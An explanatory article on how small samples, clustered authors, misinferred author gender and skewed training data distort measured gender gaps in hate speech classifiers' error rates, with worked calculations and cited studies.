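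Huang and colleagues suggested that BERT did badly because it was pretrained on Wikipedia, which is so unlike tweets. The result is weak evidence about BERT in general and no evidence about current models. But anyone who chose among these classifiers by bias score alone would have picked the least useful one in most languages. An equality difference needs to be reported with an AUC or a balanced accuracy, preferably for each gender.

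Portuguese is the exception. Its BERT model performed close to guessing but still had a score of 0.18. The test set was 15% of 1,852 posts, or about 280, of which perhaps 57 were hateful. Each error rate was calculated from so few posts that chance alone could explain much of the gap.

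## Gaps produced by chance when a group or a label is rare

An error rate on a test set estimates the rate the classifier would have on an endless supply of similar posts, and the estimate is less reliable when it is based on fewer posts. The FNR for women uses only hateful posts by women. A test set of n posts contains n × f × h(women) of these, where f is the share of posts by women and h(women) is their hate rate. Having few posts by women lowers f and label skew lowers h(women), so together they can leave very few hateful posts by women. If women and men have equal hate rates, 1,000 posts that are half by women and 40% hateful include 200 hateful posts by women. With 30% by women and 9% hateful, close to the Polish figures in the Multilingual Twitter Corpus, there are only 27, and each one the classifier misses adds 3.7 percentage points to the women's FNR.

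The standard error (SE) gives the typical distance between a measured gap and the true one. For a difference between two independent rates it is

SE = √[p(women) × (1 − p(women))/n(women) + p(men) × (1 − p(men))/n(men)],

where p is a group's error rate and n is the number of its posts with the relevant label. In large enough cells, the measured gap falls within about two standard errors of the true gap 95% of the time.

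Suppose a classifier has an FNR of 20% and an FPR of 10% for both genders, and the skewed test set has 27 hateful posts by women and 63 by men. The standard error of the FNR gap is then 9.2 points, so a measured gap of 15 points would not be unusual. The standard error of the FPR gap is only 2.2 points, because it is calculated from 273 non-hateful posts by women and 637 by men. Adding even an unlimited number of posts by men would only reduce the standard error of the FNR gap to 7.7 points, because there would still be only 27 hateful posts by women.

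### Why an absolute gap averages above zero

If the true gap is zero, the measured difference is positive by chance about as often as it is negative, and it averages zero over many test sets. FPED and FNED discard the sign, so these errors no longer cancel. With two groups, each metric averages about 0.8 × SE (the exact factor is √(2/π)), which is 7 points for FNED and 2 for FPED in the skewed test set above. Their sum would therefore average about 9 points even for a classifier that treats women and men identically.

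In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) proved that several common summaries of group gaps share this upward bias. One is the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the groups' rates from their mean, which for two groups is half the gap. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of an absolute value is at least as large as the absolute value of the average. In simulations that divided 5,000 people into 5 to 150 groups, all six summaries they tested came out too high, and the excess grew as the groups became smaller.

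The bias shrinks as the true gap grows. The average absolute gap is 1.17 standard errors when the true gap is one standard error, and 2.02 when it is two. Subtracting 0.8 standard errors from every score would therefore overcorrect large scores. The bias is most misleading when comparing datasets of different sizes, because the smallest dataset will tend to look the most unfair.

### The 2022 gender scores recalculated

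The multilingual scores in Huang's 2022 paper come from test sets that are 10% of each corpus, or about 4,425 posts in English, 483 in Spanish, 236 in Italian and 185 in Portuguese. The paper gives no confidence intervals for its sums of FPED and FNED, but its overall shares allow a rough calculation of what chance alone would produce, which can be compared with those sums.

The figures in the middle columns below are calculated from those shares, not taken from the paper. They assume that women and men have equal hate rates, that every classifier has a true FNR of 40% and a true FPR of 15% for both genders, and that posts are independent. The last column gives the reported range for the three baselines without bias correction (logistic regression, an RNN and BERT). Scores are in percentage points.

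| Language | Hateful test posts by women | Hateful test posts by men | Average score from chance alone | Score that chance exceeds 1 time in 20 | Reported scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 782 | 789 | 3 | 6 | 4.9–6.2 |
| Spanish | 78 | 94 | 9 | 19 | 15.6–27.2 |
| Italian | 17 | 38 | 16 | 33 | 12.9–30.9 |
| Portuguese | 23 | 18 | 17 | 36 | 12.8–44.1 |

Even a fair classifier would show much of the contrast between English and the other languages on test sets of these sizes. All three Italian scores are within the range expected by chance, and BERT's 12.9 is below the chance average. In Portuguese, only the RNN's score of 44.1 is above the range. The evidence for a real gap is strongest in Spanish, where logistic regression scores 27.2 and the RNN scores 25.9. The English scores are the lowest, but they are about twice the average expected by chance.

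The assumed error rates matter less than the cell sizes. If the Italian classifiers had an FNR of 20% and an FPR of 5%, the chance average would still be 12 points. Huang averaged three runs, and whether each run used a new random split matters more than the error rates. If each did, the averages would vary less than assumed in the table. The upper limit for Italian would fall to roughly 25, and the RNN's 30.9 would exceed it. The chance average would remain 16, because differences were converted to absolute values before the runs were averaged.

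The Italian classifiers could still be unfair. The standard error of their FNR gap is about 14 points, so even a measured gap of zero would be compatible with a true gap of up to 28 points in either direction. The Italian test set is too small to distinguish a fair classifier from a rather unfair one, so it can't support or refute the idea that a shortage of women made the classifiers biased.

The 2020 study by Huang and colleagues serves as an informal replication and supports the same conclusion. It used the same number of Spanish and Portuguese posts, with test sets of 15%. In Spanish, a similar RNN scored about 7 points in 2020 and 25.9 in 2022. In Portuguese, the RNN's score rose from 18 to 44, and logistic regression's from 6 to 13. The two studies differed in some training details, so chance may not account for the whole change. Still, a score that more than triples between two studies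 of the same corpus is weak evidence about that kind of classifier.

### Many posts from few accounts

The Polish results from 2020 look too large to be due to chance. The test set had about 1,638 posts, of which about 146 were hateful. If the same share of women's and men's posts were hateful, about 47 of those would be by women and 99 by men. With an FNR of 40%, chance alone would produce an FNED of 7 points on average, and more than 17 points only one time in twenty. Huang and colleagues reported FNEDs of 27 points for logistic regression, 41 for a convolutional network and 34 for the RNN.

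That calculation treats the posts as independent, but the Polish ones can't be, because all 10,919 come from only 86 accounts, an average of 127 per account. The average is about 3 in Portuguese, 1.5 in Italian, 1.3 in English and 1.05 in Spanish. Posts by one author share vocabulary and topics, so a classifier that misses one is more likely to miss the others. Ten hateful posts from one woman therefore give less information about women in general than ten hateful posts from ten women.

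Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. If each account contributes m posts to the cell, and ρ is the correlation between the classifier's errors on two posts by the same author, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Dividing the number of posts by the design effect gives the number of independent posts that would be equally informative. The standard error grows in proportion to the square root of the design effect. In the Polish test, a design effect of about 2.5 would bring the smallest of the three gaps within the range expected by chance, and a design effect of about 6 would bring the largest within it.

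Effects of that size are plausible. If 20 accounts wrote the hateful posts, about 7 each, and ρ were 0.4, the design effect would be 3.5, enough to explain the gap of 27 points but not those of 34 and 41. The paper doesn't report how many accounts wrote the hateful posts. The results from the three classifiers also aren't independent confirmations, since all three would have trouble with the same few difficult authors. If one woman with an unusual style wrote half of the women's hateful posts, the FNR for women would mostly measure how often the classifiers missed her posts.

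Hateful tweets can be even more concentrated among a few users than averages suggest. The English part of the corpus draws partly on the tweets that Waseem and Hovy collected. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, recovered 14,949 of those tweets from 1,590 users and found that two users had written 65% of the hateful ones. An earlier paper, *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (2018), attributed 1,927 racist tweets to one user, and 1,320 and 964 sexist tweets to two others. These three users wrote nearly four fifths of the roughly 5,360 hateful tweets in the original collection.

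When accounts differ this much in size, m in the formula becomes the number of hateful tweets by the author of a typical hateful tweet, which is about 1,190 here. A ρ of only 0.1 would then give a design effect of about 120, so the 5,360 hateful tweets would carry about as much information as 45 independent ones. The collection is also fragile. *You Are What You Tweet* (2020) found only six racist tweets in what could still be downloaded, probably because the main account had disappeared.

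When a few prolific authors write many of the posts, a random split by post puts their writing in both the training and test data, so the classifier can learn to recognise their style. Arango and colleagues re-ran two systems with reported F1 scores of 93% or more. After they corrected errors in the original experiments, the scores fell below 80%. When they tested the systems on users who were absent from the training data, macro-averaged F1 (the average over the classes) fell below 44%. If one gender's hateful posts come from a few accounts that are also in the training data, and the other's come from many accounts that aren't, that difference alone can produce a gap in FNR.

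A tester can measure the uncertainty by resampling authors instead of posts. The tester draws accounts at random with replacement, separately for women and men, until each group has its original number of accounts. The tester then keeps all the posts of each drawn account, recalculates the signed gap between women and men, and repeats the process perhaps a thousand times. The standard deviation of these gaps estimates the standard error and accounts for the clustering of posts by author. Even this estimate is poor if three accounts wrote most of the hateful posts, because it then depends heavily on how often each of them is drawn.

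The best remedy is a dataset with more authors. Arango and colleagues built one less concentrated in a few users by adding hateful tweets from another collection. According to *You Are What You Tweet*, they allowed each user at most 250 tweets per class and put each user's tweets entirely in either the training or the test data. These steps require account identifiers. When Arango and colleagues asked the organisers of a 2019 shared task on hate speech for them, the organisers refused, citing privacy and the view that detection should focus on language, not users.

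The Spanish part of the corpus has 4,600 accounts for 4,831 posts, so clustering does not explain its high scores. Clustering might explain the English scores, which are only slightly higher than chance would produce, because the English sources include the Waseem and Hovy tweets.

### All possible results for 56 cases

The standard error describes how one classifier's measured gap varies from one test set to another. Brzezinski and colleagues study rare groups and labels differently, by giving equal weight to all 553,270,671 possible combinations of results for 56 cases. They analyze six measures: the gaps in accuracy, flag rate, recall, FPR, precision and negative predictive value (here, the share of unflagged posts that are not hateful).

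They checked eight properties, and the measures fell into three pairs:

| Property of the gap | Accuracy, flag rate | Recall, FPR | Precision, negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution at every label share | No | No | No |
| Same distribution at every group share | No | Yes, apart from undefined values | No |
| Many distinct values even in skewed data | Yes | No | No |
| Values symmetrical around zero | Yes | Yes | No |
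| Unchanged if the two labels swap shares | Yes | No | No |
| Unchanged if the two groups swap shares | Yes | Yes | No |
| Steady probability of a gap of exactly zero | Yes | No | No |
| When the gap is undefined | Only if a group is empty | Often, if a group or the relevant label is rare | Often, if a group is rare |

Brzezinski and colleagues concluded that gaps in accuracy and flag rate are the most reliable for skewed data. In their census experiment, they trained six kinds of classifier on subsets of 1,100 people, half of them women, and varied the share of high earners from 1% to 99%. They repeated each test on 50 random splits. The accuracy and flag-rate gaps stayed fairly stable, but the recall gap became erratic when high earners were rare, and the precision gap was even more erratic.

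The standard error predicts this erratic recall gap. With 1% high earners, each subset had 11 of them and each test set had three or four, counting women and men together. Nearest neighbours, random forests and logistic regression also barely worked at that rate, with average AUCs between 0.50 and 0.52. The experiment confirms that a recall gap is unreliable when a label is rare. That doesn't make accuracy a good substitute, since it is stable partly because the rare label has little effect on it. If 9% of posts are hateful, a 20-point gap in FNR changes accuracy by less than 2 points.

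The more serious objection is that weighting every table equally makes a classifier that receives N hateful posts by women as likely to catch none of them as half or all of them. Under this assumption, the standard deviation of recall falls only from 34 percentage points with 5 hateful posts to 29 with 500. For a real classifier with a true recall of 80%, it falls from 18 points to 1.8. The finding that group shares barely affect recall gaps therefore follows from the equal weights. In an actual fairness test, a shortage of women's posts makes the recall measured on them much less certain.

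Brzezinski and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and replied that equal weights require fewer assumptions, that applications differ in how good a classifier needs to be, and that classifiers can perform badly for a while when their data change. They also acknowledged that 56 cases may exaggerate how often gaps are zero or undefined, and left other weightings to future work. Their analysis doesn't give the probability that a particular gap arose by chance.

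Very small cells can hide a real gap as easily as they create a false one. Suppose a test set has one hateful post by a woman and one by a man, and the classifier's true recall is 90% for women and 50% for men. It will catch both posts 45% of the time and miss both 5% of the time. Half of such tests would therefore show a recall gap of zero, although the true gap is 40 points.

### Corrections, intervals and tests for small cells

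The simplest safeguard is to report the signed gap with a confidence interval. The bootstrap, a common way to get an interval, draws many new samples from the test posts, with replacement, and recalculates the gap on each. This works badly for an absolute gap because every resampled value is zero or more, so the usual 95% interval nearly always starts above zero, even when the classifier treats both groups alike.

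Lum and colleagues explain a second reason why the bootstrap fails. A group's rate in the test set already differs from its true rate by chance, and resampling adds more random variation, so the variance of the resampled rate is almost twice that of the original estimate. In their simulations, 5,000 people fell into 100 groups for which the model performed equally well. The true variance in performance between groups was therefore zero, but the ordinary 95% bootstrap interval for that variance did not include zero in any of 1,000 repetitions.

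Their correction subtracts the average squared standard error of the groups' rates from the variance between groups. With only women and men, this amounts to subtracting the gap's squared standard error from the squared gap, treating a negative result as zero, and taking the square root. If an Italian classifier had a measured FNR gap of 25 points with a standard error of 14, the corrected gap would be √(25² − 14²), or about 21 points. With the same standard error, a measured gap of 14 points would shrink to zero.

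Lum and colleagues correct bootstrap intervals for chance variation from both the original sampling and the resampling. Their "double-corrected" intervals contained the true value in 93% to 99.7% of simulations. On census data, the uncorrected intervals suggested that recall differed between racial groups and between age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero. The simulations had many groups, and the ordinary bootstrap is less of a problem for a signed gap between two groups when there are plenty of posts for each combination of group and label.

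Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, avoids the normal approximation by using Bernstein's inequality, which limits the probability that an average strays far from its true value. If n is the number of independent examples, σ² the variance of each example's contribution to the gap, C the largest possible cost of an error, and γ a lower bound on the share of the rarer group, then the probability that the measured gap differs from the true one by more than t is at most

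2 × exp[−n × t² / (2σ² + 2C × t/(3γ))].

The interval widens as n or γ falls. For a gap in false negative rate (FNR), n is the number of hateful posts alone. In a trial on annotator disagreement, the 95% intervals contained the true gap every time, even with 100 examples, so the intervals are wider than necessary.

Ethayarajh calculated that a tester would need 11,903 examples to be 95% confident that a measured gap of 5 points is real. That was 3.8 times the size of WinoBias, then the largest test set for gender bias in resolving pronouns. This calculation assumes equal groups and the greatest possible variance. If one group makes up only 30% of the examples, the same formula gives about 33,000.

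A test based on the ordinary standard error needs far fewer posts. With an FNR of 40% and about 1,500 hateful posts split equally between the two groups, a measured gap of 5 percentage points is statistically significant. But with that many posts, the test would detect a true gap of 5 points only half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 3,000. Of the four test sets from 2022, only the English one has at least 1,500 hateful posts.

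*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses one of two tests, depending on cell size. For the FNR, the cells are the numbers of hateful posts that the classifier caught and missed, counted separately for women and men. If all four counts are at least 30, the tester uses a Wald test, which divides the gap by its standard error. Otherwise the tester uses a Bayesian test, which starts by treating every error rate as equally plausible, updates on the counts, and draws random pairs of rates from the resulting distribution. If the 95% interval for the gap excludes zero, the tester treats this as evidence of a difference.

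The Wald test fails in small cells because it estimates uncertainty from the measured rate. If a classifier catches all five hateful posts by women, the measured FNR for women is zero, and they add nothing to the standard error. Yet a classifier with a true FNR of 40% would catch all five about 8% of the time. For one census subgroup of two people, Ferrara and colleagues obtained a Wald interval of −20.4 to −19.2 points for a gap in favourable predictions. The bootstrap gave the same interval, but the Bayesian test gave −19 to 49 points.

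With an FNR of 40%, all four Italian and all four Portuguese counts would be below 30, the Spanish counts would be at or just above 30, and the English counts would be well above it. If an Italian classifier missed 7 of 17 hateful posts by women and 15 of 38 by men, the Bayesian interval for the FNR gap would run from about −24 to 28 points.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculated when a group is too small for any result to be significant. If 90% of all people receive an unfavourable prediction, a group needs at least 35 members before the test can find it disadvantaged, even if all of them receive one. They compared their method with the common practice of calling any gap above 10 points unfair. For some small groups, the result under the fixed limit switched between fair and unfair across random splits of the same data. For some large groups, the limit missed smaller gaps that the test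 found significant. In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) gives these false alarms and missed gaps as reasons to replace fixed limits with tests. Ethayarajh's bounds and the size-adaptive tests both assume independent cases, so neither solves the problem of a few prolific authors.

### Whether imbalance only reduces statistical power

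Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real gap. In *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue that group imbalance "only reduces power" and that significance tests on regression coefficients remain valid in large samples. If so, a small group could make a tester miss a gap but would not cause extra false alarms.

The data for their own test of author gender were almost evenly balanced, with women writing 49.9% of the 83,077 tweets in the English part of the Multilingual Twitter Corpus. They trained recurrent networks on three sets of word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, before and after applying two methods of removing gender and racial associations. They then used logistic regressions to test whether false positives and false negatives depended on the author's gender, with men as the reference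 group.

Before the embeddings were altered, none of the gender differences was statistically significant. The coefficients ranged from −0.07 to 0.05 for false positives and from −0.04 to −0.03 for false negatives. If the classifiers had a false positive rate of 15% and a false negative rate of 25%, all of these differences would be smaller than one percentage point. The largest gender coefficient after the changes, 0.25 for false positives with one set of embeddings, had a p-value of 0.07. Among 18 such coefficients, chance alone would produce about one p-value below 0.05 on average.

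This null result is informative because the test set had about 4,600 hateful tweets, half of them by women. If the tweets were independent, the standard error of the FNR gap would be about 1.3 points, and the data would be hard to reconcile with a true gap of more than about 3 points. In the regressions, the classifiers also missed significantly fewer hateful tweets by non-white authors than by white ones, so the regressions could detect differences of a few points.

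The claim about power holds for a signed difference or a regression coefficient if every cell has enough posts and the posts are independent. It doesn't hold for FPED and FNED, which average above zero even for a fair classifier and rise as cells shrink. It also fails for the Wald test when a cell has very few errors or very few correct decisions, because the standard error is too small, and for ordinary tests when posts are clustered. With a design effect of 4, an ordinary test at the 5% level would give a significant result in about 33% of cases where no gap exists.

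Low power can also distort significant results. Suppose the true FNR gap in Italian were 5 points, with a standard error of 14. The test would detect it only about 6% of the time. A measured gap would have to exceed 28 points to be significant, which is more than five times the true value. About one in six significant results would show the higher FNR for the wrong gender.

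## How errors in inferred author gender alter the gap

A standard error for the gap between women and men assumes that each author's gender is known, but most hate speech datasets do not record it. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, reviewed 135 datasets and found that 70 drew on Twitter, where researchers have only what a public profile shows, such as a name, a photo and a short description. Some datasets include demographic details of the annotators instead of the authors, as Huang and colleagues point out about a widely used set of Wikipedia comments. Researchers who want to compare women with men therefore usually have to infer each author's gender, and mistakes in that inference affect the female share, the hate rates and the error rates.

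### Photos, names, text and self-report

For the Multilingual Twitter Corpus, Huang and colleagues ran profile photos through Face++, a commercial service that estimates gender from a face. To check the results, they had three crowd workers judge each photo from a sample of 50 users per language. The majority agreed with Face++ on gender for 98% of the Italian and Polish users, 94% of the English, 92% of the Portuguese and 90% of the Spanish, or 94.4% overall. Because the samples are small, these rates are imprecise. The Spanish figure reflects five disagreements, and the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%.

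The crowd workers also saw the same photos as Face++, so their agreement shows that people and the software judge faces similarly, but not that they are right about the author. Face++ agreed less often with users' own words. In *#greysanatomy vs. #yankees* (2016), a study of Twitter users in New York, it classified as female only 82% of the 2,433 users whose profile descriptions contained a female term. Some of the others may have used a picture of somebody else.

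Many users have no usable photo. *Who Makes Trends?* (2017) lists the reasons: the account still has Twitter's default picture, the picture shows no face or several, or the user has changed it since posting. Face++ detected a face in 49% of the New York profile images. On Gab, a social network known for hosting far-right groups, *Inside the Right-Leaning Echo Chambers* (2018) found that only 47% of users even had a link to a profile picture.

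The users who drop out are probably not a random half, since people who post abuse have a reason to hide their faces. If hateful men do this more often than hateful women, requiring a photo lowers the men's hate rate more than the women's and changes the group label gap. Losing these users would not change the error rates if anonymous hate is worded like the rest, but it would if anonymous hate contains, say, more slurs. Huang and colleagues do not report how many authors they lost this way. When a picture showed several faces, they kept the user and took the first face that Face++ returned, which retains some authors but risks recording a friend's gender.

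Inferring gender from names works well for some populations. Sebo, Shamsi and Wang (2026), in *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, tested three commercial tools on 11,999 marathon runners who had stated their gender. Without the runners' nationality, NamSor failed for 4.8% of them, genderize.io for 8.0% and Gender API for 8.7%. NamSor's failure rate was 0.4% for Europeans and 12.8% for Asians. Keeping only predictions with at least 90% confidence cut its errors to 1.1%, but left about a fifth of the runners without an inferred gender.

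Error rates can also differ between women and men. In *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023) surveyed 19,924 social scientists and found that genderize.io misgendered 4.6% of them overall, but women 3.5 times as often as men. It misgendered 43% of the Chinese women.

Inferring gender from names remains difficult with large language models. In *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 assigned no gender to 92% of 10,000 Chinese given names written in the Latin alphabet. Social media users also often give no real name. *Demographics of News Sharing in the U.S. Twittersphere* (2017) cites a dataset in which 66% of Twitter users had no proper name.

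Inferring an author's gender from text is appealing because the text is always available. Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze (2022), in *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes*, trained BERT on tweets by people who had reported their gender, then used it to label posts in three hate speech datasets as masculine or feminine. They kept only predictions with a confidence above 0.8. Even so, when they tested the classifier on other tweets with self-reported gender, it was wrong about 21.6% of those it labelled masculine and 20.5% of those it labelled feminine.

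Tools that infer gender from photos, names or text usually return one of two genders. In Lockhart and colleagues' study, genderize.io therefore misclassified every non-binary respondent. In a fairness test, such a tool counts non-binary authors' posts as women's or men's, so the error rates for both groups include posts by non-binary authors. A classifier could treat these authors much worse than everyone else, and none of the test's measures would show it.

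### The shrinkage formula

Suppose that men actually wrote a share a of the posts assigned to women, and that women wrote a share b of the posts assigned to men. Suppose also that the classifier errs on the wrongly assigned posts as often as on other posts by the same gender. Each observed rate is then a mixture of the two true ones:

observed FPR(women) = (1 − a) × FPR(women) + a × FPR(men),

observed FPR(men) = b × FPR(women) + (1 − b) × FPR(men).

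Subtracting the second line from the first gives

observed gap = (1 − a − b) × true gap.

Lamy, Zhong and colleagues proved this for a general class of fairness measures in *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019). The same equation holds for FNR and for the group label gap, but a and b must be calculated from the posts that the measure uses. For an FNR gap, they are the shares of wrongly assigned posts among hateful posts only.

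The table applies the formula to the published error rates. For photos, it treats the 5.6% disagreement as the share of posts assigned the wrong gender in both groups. For names, a and b come from the runners whom each tool classified.

| Source of gender | Checked against | a | b | Share of the true gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo, Face++ (Huang and colleagues) | Crowd workers' judgement | 5.6% | 5.6% | 89% |
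| Name, NamSor (Sebo and colleagues) | Self-report | 4.6% | 5.1% | 90% |
| Name, Gender API (Sebo and colleagues) | Self-report | 5.1% | 11.3% | 84% |
| Text, BERT (Maronikolakis and colleagues) | Self-report | 20.5% | 21.6% | 58% |

Gender imbalance makes the shrinkage worse. If women and men each wrote half of 1,000 posts, a tool that mistakes 5.6% of women's posts for men's and 5.6% of men's for women's leaves 89% of the gap. If women wrote only 100 of the posts, the tool correctly labels about 94 of them as women's but also labels about 50 men's posts as women's. The share of men's posts among those labelled as women's, a, rises to 35%, and only 65% of the gap remains. The runners were half women and half men, so the values for names in the table are too optimistic for a dataset with few women.

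To correct the observed gap, a tester who knows a and b can divide it by (1 − a − b). The standard error grows by the same factor, so the corrected estimate is larger but no more certain. With the text-based errors, a test would need about three times as many posts to detect a given gap as it would with the true genders.

Random errors in inferred gender cannot create a gap, because a true gap of zero stays zero. Such errors by Face++ therefore do not explain the high gender scores in the Italian and Polish parts of the corpus. In Polish, however, the errors may not average out, because so few accounts wrote the posts that one misread photo can move more than a hundred posts from one gender to the other. For English, the correction is small. The null result of Sun and colleagues made a true FNR gap of more than about 3 points unlikely, and allowing for a 6% error rate in the inferred genders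 raises that limit to about 3.4 points.

Errors in inferred attributes can greatly shrink the measured gap in real data. Pipal and colleagues used nearly 20,000 North Carolina voters whose race and party the state records. The gap in Democratic registration between Black and white voters was 53 percentage points using recorded race, but 36% to 65% smaller using race inferred from names, depending on the tool. The simple formula does not apply exactly, because race has more than two categories and some tools left voters unlabelled, but the gap shrank as the formula predicts.

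### When the same words decide gender and hate

The formula fails if the wrongly assigned posts are unusual for their gender. For this reason, Huang and colleagues did not infer gender from the tweets. Grouping posts by gender inferred from their text could itself create a difference between the groups.

Their own analysis of the English tweets shows how close the two tasks are. It ranked words by how well each predicted the author's photo-inferred gender. The ten most predictive words for women included "adorable", "yoga", "stressed" and "awareness", while the ten for men included "idiot", "idiots", "fucking" and a racial slur, along with "players", "match" and "bro". Several words on the men's list, but none on the women's, are likely to raise a hate speech classifier's score.

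Such words can produce a gap where none exists, as in this invented example. Women and men each write 1,000 harmless posts, 200 of them with profanity, and 500 hateful posts, 300 of them with profanity. The hate speech classifier ignores gender. It flags 40% of harmless posts with profanity and 5% of those without, and it catches 90% of hateful posts with profanity and 50% of those without. A gender classifier trained on other tweets assigns every post with profanity to a man and identifies the author's gender correctly for 80% of the rest.

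| | Women, true | Men, true | Women, inferred | Men, inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Hate rate | 33% | 33% | 20% | 40% |
| FPR | 12% | 12% | 5% | 17% |
| FNR | 26% | 26% | 50% | 20% |

The inferred genders make the dataset falsely show a gender imbalance, a group label gap of 20 points and two large gaps in error rates. Dividing by (1 − a − b) would only enlarge the false gaps.

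The same mechanism can hide unfairness. If the hate speech classifier instead flags 60% of women's harmless posts with profanity and 20% of men's, and nothing else changes, the true FPR is 16% for women and 8% for men. But all those posts still count as men's, and the inferred rates remain 5% and 17%. The tester therefore still concludes that the classifier is harsher on men.

Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021) proved in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* that this ambiguity is general. For any classifier that is not already the best possible, the same observations can fit a true recall gap of either zero or 100 points, unless the tester has some cases where true gender, true label and prediction are all known. A more accurate gender classifier does not reliably solve this problem. They constructed a case in which the most accurate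 possible predictor of gender turns a true gap of zero into a measured gap of 100 points.

They also tried seven gender classifiers, each 82% to 85% accurate, on census data, where the task was to predict high income. The true gap in recall was 11.5 points, but the measured gap ranged from 10 to 20 points. Six of the seven estimates were too large, whereas random errors would have made them too small. The gender classifiers used the same personal details as the income classifier, much as a text-based gender classifier uses the same words as a hate speech classifier.

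*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives a simpler example. A lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and no one in a poor one. Seventy of the 100 applicants in the rich neighbourhood belong to group A, and 70 of the 100 in the poor one belong to group B, so the true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B. A tester who infers group from neighbourhood finds rates of 100% and 0%. The measured gap grows from 40 points to 100 because neighbourhood determines both the inferred group and the outcome.

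It is hard to tell how far this affects published results on hate speech. In HateXplain, a dataset of posts from Twitter and Gab, Maronikolakis and colleagues found that annotators had labelled 33% of the masculine posts and 15% of the feminine ones hateful. If the gender errors were random, the true group label gap would be about 32 points. If their gender classifier tended to label posts with hateful wording as masculine, the true gap could be far smaller. The distortion need not always favour women. In another dataset they used, 25% of the feminine posts were labelled "offensive" but not "hateful", compared with 12% of the masculine ones, so the classifier evidently did not assign all rude language to men.

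Inferring gender from photos or names is safer because the hate speech classifier doesn't use them as input. Errors in the inferred gender can still correlate with the classifier's errors, for example if the gender tool is less accurate on names from some countries and the classifier is less accurate on posts from those countries.

### A large study with authors' own labels

In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) tested emotion classifiers using self-reported gender. Their data were 1.7 million posts by 146,883 people on TalkLife, a platform for sharing emotional experiences. Users state their gender in their profile and tag each post with their mood, so neither label came from an annotator or an inference tool. The team preregistered the analysis for dictionaries and trained classifiers, and later added nine large language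 models. They counted two kinds of error: calling a negative mood positive or the reverse, and calling an emotional post neutral.

Across 414 combinations of model and emotion category, error rates were consistently higher for men. In the registered tests, models confused positive and negative significantly more often for men in 43 of 45 model and emotion combinations, and the rate was not significantly higher for women in any test. The tests somewhat overstate the significance of these differences because they treated posts as independent, although each author wrote about 12 on average, but this would not explain why the direction was so consistent. The language models showed the same pattern.

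The gap was large enough to affect other research. In 48% of the combinations of model and emotion, the classifier's errors alone would make a group of men and a group of women appear to differ by more than 10%, even if both groups felt the emotion equally often.

A hate speech dataset of this kind would give the joint table directly, so there would be no shrinkage to correct. If 3% of 1.7 million posts were hateful and women wrote half of them, each gender would have about 25,000 hateful posts. With an FNR of 20%, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.35 percentage points, or 0.7 with a design effect of 4. Researchers could also use photo, name and text tools to infer the same authors' gender and check whether the tools' errors are related to the classifier's. TalkLife lets users choose "nonbinary" or enter their own term, although Smirnov and colleagues had too few posts from these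 users to analyse.

Some people would still misstate their gender, and Lockhart and colleagues note that online trolls are especially likely to present false identities. Annotators would also still have to supply the hate labels, because although authors can say what they felt, few would label their own posts hateful. Annotators may not read women and men equally well. In a separate set of 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events, Smirnov and colleagues found that the majority of five annotators chose the wrong emotion for 23% of the men's texts and 18% of the women's.

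Researchers who can't get self-reported gender for a whole dataset could ask a sample of the people who wrote the posts. Awasthi and colleagues found that they could estimate a gap accurately by combining an existing gender classifier with the true gender for a small number of well-chosen cases. Even a random sample would let a tester estimate a and b separately for each label, if it included enough hateful and harmless posts by each gender. The tester could also check whether the hate speech classifier errs unusually often on posts whose author was assigned the wrong gender.

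## How skewed training data makes a classifier treat the groups differently

Unequal hate rates in the training set can change the classifier itself, whereas unequal hate rates, small cells and wrongly inferred genders in a test set change only the measured gap. If women's posts in the training data are hateful less often than men's, the classifier can learn to treat signs of a female author as evidence against hate. It will then rate a woman's post as less likely to be hateful than an otherwise identical post by a man, even on a test set with equal hate rates.

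### When wording reveals the author's gender

The probability a classifier gives that a post is hateful depends on how common hate is among similar training posts and how strongly the post's content suggests hate. How common hate is sets the starting odds (the probability that a post is hateful divided by the probability that it isn't), and the evidence from the content multiplies them.

Suppose women and men each wrote half the training posts, 20% of the women's posts and 40% of the men's are labeled as hate, and the wording of each post reveals the author's gender. The starting odds of hate are then 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for a woman's post and 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 for a man's. If the rest of the post doubles the odds, they rise to 0.5 and 1.33, or probabilities of .33 and .57. With a threshold of .5, the classifier flags only the man's post. The rest of the post has to multiply the odds by 4 before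 the classifier flags a woman's post, but only by 1.5 for a man's.

The classifier therefore has a higher false positive rate (FPR) for men's posts and a higher false negative rate (FNR) for women's. The size of the gaps depends on how well content separates the labels. For example, if the natural logarithm of the factor is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 2 for hateful posts and −2 for harmless ones, the AUC is .92 within each gender. The FPR is then 5% for women and 11% for men, and the FNR is 38% for women and 21% for men.

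An ordinary accuracy check won't reveal the problem, because the gender cue slightly improves accuracy. On test data with the same joint table, this classifier is 86.7% accurate. One that ignored gender and started every post from the overall hate rate of 30% would be 86.1% accurate.

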